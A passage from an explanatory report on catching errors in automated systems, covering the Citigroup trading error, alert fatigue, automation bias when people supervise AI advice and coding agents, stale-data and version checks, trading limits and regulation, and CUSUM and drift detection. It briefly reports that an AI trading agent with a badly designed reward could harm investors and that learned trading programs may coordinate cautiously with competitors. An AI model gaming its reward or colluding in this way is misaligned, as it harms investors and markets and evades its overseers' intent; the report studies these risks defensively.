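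The trader checked the order's size in a field that had failed. The field normally multiplied the quantity by the index price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. That looked right because the trader intended to sell $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible without scrolling. There were 65 warnings from hard limits, which stop an order and don't allow an override. The rest came from soft limits, which a trader can dismiss. The window offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader clicked the second without reading the whole list. At two seconds per warning, reading them all would have taken about 24 minutes.

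The warning about the total value, which had a soft limit of $100 million, would have been the most useful. It was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing market data it showed only that the total "cannot be found". The lack of an index price had therefore disabled two checks on the same mistake. A final window did show the correct total of the remaining orders, $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

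### Why traders dismiss warnings

Ignoring warnings can be a reasonable habit if nearly all of them are false. Suppose one order in 10,000 is wrong, and a check flags 99% of the wrong orders and 1% of the correct ones. In a million orders, it flags 99 wrong ones and 9,999 correct ones. A trader who dismisses every warning unread is right 99% of the time but lets through all 99 of the wrong orders that the check flagged.

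Citigroup's traders had reason to develop this habit. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits, explaining that such warnings often appeared because of problems with market data. This time a software update had wrongly applied limits to the company's own orders, and Citigroup suffered a minor loss. Linklaters suggests that the window's design may have trained traders to dismiss its warnings. Citigroup's internal auditors also found in 2020 that managers in its European share business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft limits.

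The monitoring teams had the same difficulty with volume. Within six seconds, the trading system produced 284 alerts, one for each incoming order above $25 million. The team that normally handled them was on leave, and the desk covering for it, which usually watched clients' orders, did not escalate them. As prices fell across Europe, the desk answered clients' questions and searched the newswires for a cause, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

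A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, so the team saw only eight and missed most of the value involved. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled everything, and followed up four hours later.

One team missed the error because it received too many alerts, and the other because its alerts were filtered too heavily. A single suspended order is routine, but 234 from one basket are not, and a team whose filter shows only eight cannot see the difference. One combined alert with the total value would have made it visible. Citigroup had recognised part of this problem in 2018, when staff working through unranked alerts one by one saw a rejected sell order too late and the company lost $2.7 million. Its review called for ranking alerts by value.

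The trader found the error by accident. At 09:07 they opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. They expected a positive position of $1.075 billion and saw a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. After several attempts, they cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. The trader could recognise the error because the risk system measured the company's actual position and they knew what it should be.

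### The controls that worked

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows how far the orders got:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Created by the typing error | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits on order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the trading system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
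| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Automatic controls thus stopped or suspended about 94% of the value. The trading program also limited the damage by spreading its sales over the rest of the day. Before the cancellation, it had sold $1.4 billion, which was less than 1% of what it had received but 24 times what the trader had wanted to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

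The hard limits applied to each share separately and allowed up to $2 billion, so they let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million. The company's New York desk had used a hard limit on the value of a whole basket since 2013. According to the FCA, the same limit in London would have cancelled every order.

One of the safeguards was out of date. It suspended trading in a share if the price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because the pandemic was making prices swing widely, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the safeguard suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days later.

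An outdated safety limit is easy to overlook when it is too loose, because it causes no trouble on ordinary days. Traders complain when a limit that is too tight blocks their orders.

### Why people stop checking

Bainbridge explained decades ago why human operators are often a weak safeguard. She cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who rarely intervene also lose the skill and detailed knowledge they need in an emergency.

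Computers make the supervisor's job even harder by deciding faster and weighing more factors than a person can follow, so the supervisor can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. Frequent practice with real faults might keep supervisors alert, but Bainbridge warned against making the system fail more often for this purpose, because supervisors would stop trusting it.

A short run of good results can make people check an automated system less carefully. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,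 accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers supplied the suggestions instead of using a real product, and an error rate of 30% is high, so the figures may not apply to hospitals.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra work, and those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer.

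A convincing presentation can make people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the advice included a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice in 77% of cases, compared with 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice in only 35% of cases, compared with 92% without a citation. Overall, beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

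Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people who supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the provided tests, and in two it passed those tests despite a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). For 79% of the defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

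Participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A single correct task may have been enough to stop participants from monitoring effectively, whereas Bainbridge expected this to take a long period of acceptable operation.

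These participants had only one agent to supervise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output may overwhelm reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It also argues that approving work without understanding it is meaningless.

### When human review helps

The Allegheny staff are the best evidence that people can correct a faulty system. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers later opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. This suggests that the staff had good reasons to depart from the score.

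Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. The evidence that they corrected these is clear only at the top of the scale, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They also apparently corrected individual cases without recognising the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, though they might also have trusted those inputs and stopped checking the original records.

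De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to staff having independent information. Staff heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, which contained the correct values where the tool had read zero. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study cannot separate the effects of these causes, and staff trained after the tool was introduced may do worse.

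Medical trials also give a less alarming picture than the mammogram experiment. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Specialists adopted the wrong result in a way that could have harmed the patient in 12 of them, which is 10% of the errors and 0.2% of all observations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is weaker evidence, because the notes do not show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

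Human review does not necessarily improve on the system it supervises. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors using AI did better on average than doctors without it, but not necessarily better than the AI alone.

The design of a review affects whether people catch errors. Research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to think about the problem first, but they like such systems less. Another approach directs attention to the cases that need it. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Some doctors also received a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models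 from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light can help only if the other models do not make the same mistake, which is less certain when all of them work from the same outdated record.

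## Which checks catch the error before the system acts?

Citigroup's automatic controls stopped or suspended most of its mistaken order, while the staff who received the alerts stopped none of it. Automatic checks can run before every action, however fast the system is. Checks on the information usually come first, followed by checks on the settings behind the action and then limits on the action itself.

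### How old may a price be?

The simplest check is a limit on the age of the data. The source marks each price with the time it applied, and the program does not act on a price older than the limit.

A suitable limit depends on how fast the price moves. Upward and downward moves partly cancel, so the typical size of a price change grows with the square root of time. If σ is the standard deviation of the change over one second, the standard deviation over *t* seconds is σ√*t*. Let *d* be the largest error the owner can tolerate and *z* the safety margin in standard deviations. The price is recent enough if

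*z*σ√*t* ≤ *d*, which means *t* ≤ (*d* / *z*σ)²

With σ = 1 basis point (0.01%), *d* = 3 basis points and *z* = 3, the maximum age is 1 second. If price changes follow a bell curve, a 1-second-old price is off by more than 3 basis points about 0.3% of the time. Real prices jump more often than they would under a bell curve, so the true figure is somewhat higher.

A σ of 1 basis point means a typical move of about 1.5% over a trading day of six and a half hours. If volatility quadruples, the maximum age falls to (3/12)² seconds, or about 62 milliseconds. A program that kept the old limit would still accept one-second-old prices, which would be off by more than 3 basis points 45% of the time.

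The limit applies to the price's age when the order takes effect, so it includes the time after the decision. If an order takes 100 milliseconds to reach the exchange, the price can be up to 900 milliseconds old at the decision on a calm day. On the turbulent day no price is recent enough, and the owner has to find a faster connection, accept larger errors or stop trading.

The program could recalculate σ continually from its own data feed, but if the feed freezes, the price in it stops changing, the estimate of σ falls towards zero, and the permitted age grows without limit. The formula therefore needs a fixed upper bound on the age.

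Timestamps can also mislead. If the program records when it read a price instead of when the exchange published it, a frozen feed looks current. The Aave update gave an old exchange rate a new timestamp. If the program's clock runs half a second behind the exchange's, every price seems half a second newer than it is.

### Heartbeats, sequence numbers and second sources

A price may be old because nothing has changed or because the connection has failed. To tell these apart, many data sources send a heartbeat, a short message at fixed intervals even when there is no new data. If heartbeats arrive every 200 milliseconds, the program can treat half a second without one as a failure. It will still miss a fault that stops the price calculation but not the heartbeats.

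Sequence numbers reveal lost messages. A program that receives messages 1041, 1042 and 1044 can detect that 1043 is missing and request a resend. But if everything after 1042 is lost, no higher number arrives to reveal the gap. Putting the latest sequence number into each heartbeat solves this. Neither method can show that message 1044 contains a wrong price.

Comparing the price with a second source can catch an outdated price if the two sources are independent. Two data vendors that resell the same exchange feed will both give outdated prices when that feed freezes. If two independent sources disagree, the program can't tell which one is wrong, but adding a third lets it use the middle value.

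The second source can be much older than the first if it is meant to catch large errors. For a tolerance of 10%, the formula with σ = 1 and *z* = 3 allows an age of about 111,000 seconds, or nearly five trading days, ignoring overnight price changes. Even the previous day's price would have exposed Moonwell's valuation of a $2,200 token at $1.12. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025), from the industry body that supervises US brokers, recommends choosing reference data so that a substitute is available, such as the last trade or the previous day's closing price. Citigroup's order screen had no such substitute when its index price went missing.

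### Testing the data that feed a model

A model with a thousand inputs needs checks on all of them. Engineers write "data unit tests", rules about what a table should contain, for example that no price is negative or that at least 90% of rows have a value. Software applies them to each new batch of data and can block a batch that fails.

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues argued in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019) that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain in a model's speed or accuracy. According to ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper*, hundreds of product teams at Google used the paper's system on several petabytes of data a day. Similar tools have since spread through the industry. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study based on seven sessions with practitioners, found that teams in three of them tracked the quality of the tables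 that feed their models. One fault that came up was that "the data didn't get refreshed".

The tests are widely used, which suggests that companies find them worthwhile but does not show how many errors they catch. *PrismaDV* (2026) reports that corrupted data still often spreads unnoticed until something fails. It proposes tests tailored to how the data will be used, since noise that some models tolerate would ruin another task.

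False alarms are a serious obstacle to data checks. In *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues write that existing methods produce too many of them and need manual tuning, and that new batches almost always contain some corrupted inputs. If a thousand inputs each have a 1% chance of a false alarm, a batch sets off ten on average. A company that blocked every batch with an alarm would almost never update its model, which would then rely on outdated data.

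More recent work has not solved the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists noisy and badly prioritised alerts among 19 challenges. It also notes that a model can behave erratically on valid data, and that a detectable change in the data does not always make the model worse.

### Checking again at the moment of action

Information that passes all these tests can still change before the action takes effect. A version check blocks the action if that happens. For example, a program reads a record at version 17, decides, and sends its change with the condition "only if the record is still at version 17". The service that holds the record compares the version numbers and makes the change in a single step, so the record can't change in between. AWS's delayed Enactor lacked such a condition.

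Most websites offer no equivalent. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) identifies this lack as the root cause of errors by AI agents that operate a web browser, because seconds can pass between the agent's view of a page and its click. Its remedy is to check for relevant changes immediately before the click, which shortens the gap but does not eliminate it.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested AI agents on 66 banking, travel and office tasks, each with at least two steps so that something could change between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that rewriting prompts, merging steps and monitoring for changes together reduced the share of runs vulnerable to such a change from 12% to 8%.

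Approvals can also go out of date. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studies software that adjusts itself while running, with a language model approving each adjustment. The software's situation keeps changing after the approval, so an adjustment that was acceptable when approved may be harmful when it takes effect. The experiment isolated this problem by treating every approval as correct when given. An approval that expires or applies only to one version of the situation would help here, but a more accurate model would not.

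Version checks also reject actions that are still right, a point made in the title of *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), a paper on guards for AI agents. Suppose colleagues edit a document every 10 seconds on average, and an agent takes 6.5 seconds between reading and writing. A check on the whole document rejects 1 − e^(−0.65), or 48%, of the agent's changes. If only one edit in twenty affects the paragraph the agent is using, checking a separate version number for that paragraph reduces the rejection rate to 3%.

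### Settings that expire and rules that always hold

A setting can have a maximum age too. When a temporary limit expires, the software automatically restores the previous value. FINRA found that some brokers had no procedure to make sure temporary changes to trading limits were reversed. It recommends that brokers who automate the reversal also check that it works. An expiry date would have been enough to restore the price threshold that Citigroup loosened for the pandemic.

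When a setting expires, the system should switch to a stricter value, because having no limit could be worse than having an old one. An expiry date is a guess, and conditions may change before it arrives. Busy staff may also renew a setting without looking at it.

An invariant is a rule that must always hold, such as "total sales never exceed the owner's order". The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published a briefing on trading algorithms in February 2026. According to the text in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of small orders with the large order they came from, to prevent loops. Knight Capital lacked this comparison. Chaos Labs, replying to critics in the forum discussion of its *Post-Mortem*, announced an invariant for Aave's price caps. Before sending an update, its software will check that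 the new cap is no lower than the current exchange rate plus a margin for growth.

Invariants, which are rules that must always hold, can catch faults that nobody predicted, but only if somebody wrote the right rule. A check on total sales would not have caught the sell program of May 2010, because the program sold exactly what its owner had ordered. Such a check also misses errors when the sales record is empty, because the total is then zero and the check always passes.

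### Trying out a change

Before a change goes live, engineers can test it on a copy of the live system. LlamaRisk called for such a simulation in its *Post-Mortem* on Aave. Aave's program already had a function that showed whether the cap was holding the price down.

Chaos Labs tested its updates in simulation, and thousands had gone through safely. It explained that the outdated stored rate "fell outside the scenario space typically covered". Testing on a copy of the live system would include forgotten values like this one, which people inventing scenarios would not think to add.

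A simulation is less useful for predicting how other people will react. For example, a replay of recorded prices would not show a large sale by the system pushing the price down. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined such tests at ten firms that trade with their own money. The firms used theoretical scenarios, past periods of market stress, or both. Some firms' tests were too simple or covered too few situations. Others quickly added each new period of stress to their test data, which kept the tests up to date.

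Two programs can each pass their own tests and still fail together, for instance if one sends a price in euros and the other reads it as cents. Chaos Labs described the Aave error as an "integration gap" of this sort between its own software and the program on the blockchain. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires trading firms to test their algorithms together with the exchange's systems and to repeat the test after a material change to either.

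In a trial run often called shadow mode, the new version makes decisions from live data, but the software only records them. Staff can then compare them with the decisions of the version in use. This exposes a wrong unit at once but not a missing sales record, because no orders go out and no confirmations are due. Someone also has to read the comparison, and apparently no one at Aave did, if its agent really did compute a similar mismatch a month before it went live.

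Gradual release gives the new version a small share of the real work. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly and scrutinised small pilot trades. If a fault affects a share *p* of all actions, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* pilot actions is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one order in 100, a pilot of 300 orders has a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%, and the pilot needs about 30,000 orders to reach 95%. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a second reaches that number in half a minute, but staff also need a way to recognise the error. A pilot will not reveal a fault that appears only in a panic unless a panic occurs during the pilot.

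Gradual release also requires that old and new versions can run safely side by side. Knight installed its new code in stages, and the disaster began on the one server that never received it.

### The worst value each limit permits

LlamaRisk recommended that, before giving any automated agent authority over its settings, Aave review what would happen if the agent made the most extreme update its limits allow. Most tests instead examine what a system is likely to do. The review would have covered raising the stored rate by the permitted 3% and moving the stored time as far forward as possible. It has to test such changes in combination because each looks harmless by itself.

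Citigroup's limits would have failed such a review because they permitted a total of about $698 billion, more than the mistaken order of $444 billion. They allowed up to $2 billion in each stock, and the basket contained 349 orders.

Changes that each stay within a single-step limit can still add up over time. A rise of 3% every three days comes to 34% in a month. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations of a trading model may similarly add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A limit on the total change since the last full test would catch this buildup.

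### Hard limits on size, price and rate

The last checks test only the action. A size limit blocks unusually large orders, a price collar blocks orders too far from a reference price, and a rate limit blocks too many orders in a short time. RTS 6 also requires an execution throttle, which switches a program off after a set number of repetitions until a designated person turns it back on.

The invented share program from the start of this report needs twenty orders of 500 shares to finish its task. With a throttle at 25 orders, the version with the empty sales record would stop at 12,500 shares. Without the throttle, it would reach 300,000 after a minute. The version with the frozen feed would pass every limit, because it sends twenty orders of normal size, and selling at €48.80 instead of €49.50 is well within a collar of, say, 5%.

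Hard limits cap the damage even when they do not detect the error. With an independent reference price of €50, the program can lose at most 12,500 × €2.50, or €31,250, compared with selling at that price. A collar based on the frozen price does not guarantee this maximum.

ESMA has tightened its description of a hard limit. Traders must not be able to get around the limit by changing its parameters or splitting a blocked order, and a block that the trading desk can dismiss does not qualify. Soft limits should have lower thresholds and ideally require active input, such as retyping the order details, whereas at Citigroup hundreds of soft warnings were dismissed with one click.

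FINRA found that some brokers had set limits too loosely for their business or could not explain how they had chosen them. Some had excluded certain types of order from their price controls. Others relied on several separate controls without looking at a customer's combined activity.

### What the US and EU rules require

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The table compares the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) with RTS 6, which the FCA also applies in the UK.

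| | Rule 15c3-5 (US) | RTS 6 (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| Single orders | Reject orders beyond set prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates | Price collars and maximum values and volumes |
| Many orders together | Credit or capital limits for each customer and the broker | Message limits, execution throttles, market and credit risk limits |
| Before release | No specific tests | Tests in a separate environment, sign-off, preset limits on early trading |
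| After trades | Immediate reports to surveillance staff | Comparison with outside records, in real time where possible |
| Emergencies | No specific tool | Alerts within five seconds and a way to cancel all open orders |
| Yearly review | The chief executive certifies it | Senior management approves it |

Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to keep direct and exclusive control of their financial limits, so a broker cannot leave it to the exchange to set them. Both rules let firms choose the numbers, which suits firms of different sizes but also makes possible the loose limits that FINRA found.

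Neither rule sets a maximum age for market data. ESMA's briefing mentions warnings about old data feeds, but as an example for firms that do not use trading algorithms and so are not covered by RTS 6's requirements on order checks. Algorithmic trading firms need these warnings at least as much.

The evidence on how well the rules work is limited. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms in its review, but this does not show how many errors the controls stop. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls in 2024, following the 2022 Nordic flash crash that Citigroup's order had set off. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA now expects firms to record how often each control triggers. Published counts, together with the share of blocked orders that were actually wrong, would be much better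 evidence of how well the controls work than a list of controls.

### Regulators on AI in trading

Regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI. FINRA says its rules are technologically neutral and still apply when a firm uses generative AI. It warns that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors, the firm or the market. It also lists outdated training data as a source of inaccurate output. It suggests that firms consider human oversight of agents, records of their actions, and limits on what they may do, but does not require any of these.

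ESMA's advice is more specific. It describes firms that use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional program then turns into orders, often with no human involved. ESMA advises firms to set limits that account for the full range of possible signals, retest after retraining a model, and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The briefing, which is not binding, adds that the EU's AI Act does not currently class trading algorithms as high-risk, though the list of high-risk systems is subject to yearly review.

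The focus on limits makes sense because a limit on order size works the same way whether a person, a formula or a neural network chose the order. But it protects less against a badly chosen goal, because a program that has learned to trade cautiously alongside its competitors, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, may never send an order that is too large or too fast.

### What the checks cost

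Stricter checks block more good actions. If new prices arrive every 100 milliseconds, a check that rejects prices older than 62 milliseconds stops the program 38% of the time even when nothing is wrong. Checks can also fail. If an action needs ten independent checks and each works 99.9% of the time, the system is available 99% of the time and down for about seven hours a month.

Skipping a failed check avoids the interruption but removes the protection when it may matter most. A program can often block only some actions instead. Without a current price, for instance, it could stop sending new orders but still cancel old ones. RTS 6 allows firms to release a blocked order in exceptional cases, after the risk team has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

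Checks that protect individual firms may also harm the market. If many firms lower the maximum age of the data they accept when volatility rises, they may all withdraw at the same moment and leave sellers without buyers.

A check can also defeat another safeguard. Chaos Labs raised this objection to pausing Aave's liquidations after an abnormal price drop. Suppose a circuit breaker (an automatic pause) stops liquidations whenever the cap is far below the reported exchange rate, and an attacker inflates that rate from 1.23 to 1.35. The cap correctly holds the price near 1.23, about 9% below the reported rate, but the gap triggers the breaker as if there were a fault. The attacker can therefore stop liquidations, leaving unsafe loans open while their collateral loses value.

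Checking only the updates to the cap avoids most of this problem, but that check also depends on the current exchange rate. An attacker who inflated the rate during an update could make the check reject a correct cap, leaving the old one in force. This would do little harm if the old cap was set the previous month, but one not updated for a year would leave the attacker much more room to inflate the rate.

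## How fast can a running error be detected and stopped?

Some errors get past every check, and the damage then depends on how fast they cause losses and how long they run:

damage = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to stop)

Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 45 minutes, about $10 million a minute. At that rate, limiting the loss to $5 million would have required detecting and stopping the error within 30 seconds. A limit of $1 million would have left 6 seconds, which is too short for a person to read an alarm and judge it, so the software would have had to stop itself.

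An owner who needs more time to stop an error can also limit how fast the system can lose money. If Knight's router had been able to send only a tenth as many orders per minute, it would have taken about five minutes to lose the $5 million.

The formula's constant loss rate is a simplification. Large positions cost disproportionately more to sell than small ones, so Knight's later minutes were probably more expensive than its first. At Aave, by contrast, the liquidations were over after about two minutes, so a correction after ten minutes would have saved no more than the actual one after four hours.

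### Adding up the evidence

A single decision rarely proves that something is wrong. Suppose a trading firm measures *x*, the number of standard deviations by which each trade's loss exceeds the normal average. Normally *x* averages 0, and after a fault it averages δ. If δ = 1, a typical trade after the fault loses one standard deviation more than the normal average, but about one normal trade in six loses at least that much too.

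The statistician Ewan Page published a method in 1954 that adds up such weak evidence. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each trade, it compares how likely the result would be with and without a fault:

evidence = ln(probability of *x* after a shift / probability of *x* without one)

If the results follow a bell curve, the two probabilities are proportional to e^(−(*x* − δ)²/2) and e^(−*x*²/2), and the evidence simplifies to δ*x* − δ²/2. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field, give the update rule for the running sum *W*:

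new *W* = max(0, old *W* + evidence)

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. In this invented example, δ = 1, *b* = 3 and a fault begins with the fourth trade:

| Trade | *x* | Evidence (*x* − 0.5) | Running sum *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 (alarm) |

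None of the last four trades would be unusual on its own. Without the floor at zero, months of normal trading would build up a large negative sum, which a fault would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

### False alarms and delay

Without a fault, the evidence averages −δ²/2 per decision, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a fault it averages +δ²/2, and the sum takes about *b* / (δ²/2) decisions to reach the threshold. Meanwhile, the average time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^*b*, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) sets out. An owner who wants about *N* decisions between false alarms can therefore set *b* = ln *N*, which gives

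average delay ≈ ln *N* / (δ²/2)

This approximation is accurate only for large thresholds. With one false alarm per million decisions, ln *N* is 13.8, so a shift of 1 takes about 28 decisions to detect and a shift of 0.1 takes about 2,800.

One false alarm per million decisions sounds rare, but a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would produce one every 17 minutes. Fortunately, the logarithm grows slowly, so it costs little to make false alarms much rarer:

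| Time between false alarms, at 1,000 decisions a second | Delay for a shift of 1 | Delay for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 28 decisions (0.03 seconds) | 2,800 decisions (2.8 seconds) |
| One day | 37 (0.04 seconds) | 3,700 (3.7 seconds) |
| One year | 48 (0.05 seconds) | 4,800 (4.8 seconds) |

A small error can do more total damage than a large one before the alarm sounds, because it takes longer to detect. If one standard deviation is €10, a shift of one standard deviation costs €10 a trade for 28 trades, or €280. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations costs only €1 a trade but lasts for 2,800 trades, so it costs €2,800.

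The simplest alternative, called a Shewhart chart, checks each trade separately and raises an alarm only if that trade is extreme. If set to give one false alarm per million trades, it would take more than 11,000 trades on average to detect a shift of 1, compared with 28 for CUSUM. It works well for huge errors, such as a mistyped order, which a single trade can reveal.

Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms in one simulated run, where the average shifts by 0.1 standard deviations after 500 observations. The change is too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay was lucky, since the average delay at a threshold of 2 is several times longer.

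CUSUM also depends on the size of shift it is set to find. A detector set for a shift of 1 adds *x* − 0.5 at each step. If the true shift is only 0.1, it adds −0.4 on average, and the sum keeps dropping to zero as it would with no shift. Setting the detector for too small a shift is much less serious. If the true shift is 1, a detector set for 0.1 raises the alarm after about 145 decisions, which is still only a fraction of a second. Owners who don't know what fault to expect can run several detectors side by side, but this produces more false alarms.

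The formula assumes that every decision brings new evidence. A thousand decisions based on the same frozen price within one second mostly repeat the same evidence, so the real delay can be far longer than the table's figures.

The detector also can't count a trade until its outcome is known. If the firm makes 1,000 trades a second and learns each result after a minute, a detector that needs 28 observations instead of 2,800 shortens the total delay by less than 5%.

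### Drift detectors on published tests

Engineers often track how many of a model's predictions turn out wrong. "Drift" is a change over time in the data or in how the inputs relate to the right answer. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) describes two of the best-known drift detectors. DDM compares the model's current error rate with the lowest it has reached. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and shortens it if the older and newer parts differ by more than chance would explain.

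Two tests from autumn 2026 had nearly opposite results for these detectors. *What Changed* (Oda, 2026) used artificial data streams of 20,000 observations, most of them with a change halfway through. DDM detected changes quickly, within 21 to 660 observations, and missed only 5% of them. But at its standard settings it also raised false alarms in 80% of the runs without a change. ADWIN raised fewer false alarms but missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream.

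Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle compared ten drift detectors on 16 datasets in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (2026). ADWIN found the most changes but was among the most prone to false alarms, while DDM was slow and conservative. No detector was best on every measure, and the detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

The disagreement probably comes in part from the models that the detectors were watching. Iovine and colleagues demonstrate how much this matters with one gradually changing stream and three common types of model:

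| Model | Detector | Average delay (observations) | Changes missed | Observations between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 40% | 9,728 |
| | CUSUM | 2,858 | 60% | 91,195 |
| | DDM | 2,689 | 70% | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 603 | 20% | 6,846 |
| | CUSUM | 975 | 40% | 70,801 |
| | DDM | 711 | 40% | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 405 | 30% | 4,365 |
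| | CUSUM | 841 | 30% | 28,891 |
| | DDM | 358 | 80% | 23,130 |

DDM produced false alarms about 170 times as often with the second model as with the first, so a published ranking is a poor guide for an owner with a different model. A safer approach would be to introduce known faults into a copy of the system and measure how long the detector takes to detect them. Both studies also mostly used standard settings, which may have put some detectors at a disadvantage.

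After an alarm, staff still have to decide how to respond. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* criticises research on drift detectors for assuming that the answer is to retrain the model. If a data feed has frozen, retraining fits the model to the faulty data. Oda found that retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% when the rule linking inputs to answers had changed. When only the inputs had shifted, retraining used 2,000 labelled examples and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%.

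### Finding a wrong objective

Some detectors monitor only the inputs, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. In Oda's test, one such detector found a shift in the inputs after 1,000 observations and raised no false alarms, but it missed every change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer. Oda's own detector could find both kinds of change. When outcomes arrived 1,000 observations late, it found changes in that relation exactly 1,000 observations later, but the delay did not affect its detection of shifts in the inputs.

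Both kinds of monitoring can miss a wrongly set objective. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of health needs had ordinary inputs and predicted costs well, so a detector that tracked its errors in predicting costs would have found no problem. Drift detectors also look for change, so they would not detect an objective that has been wrong from the start.

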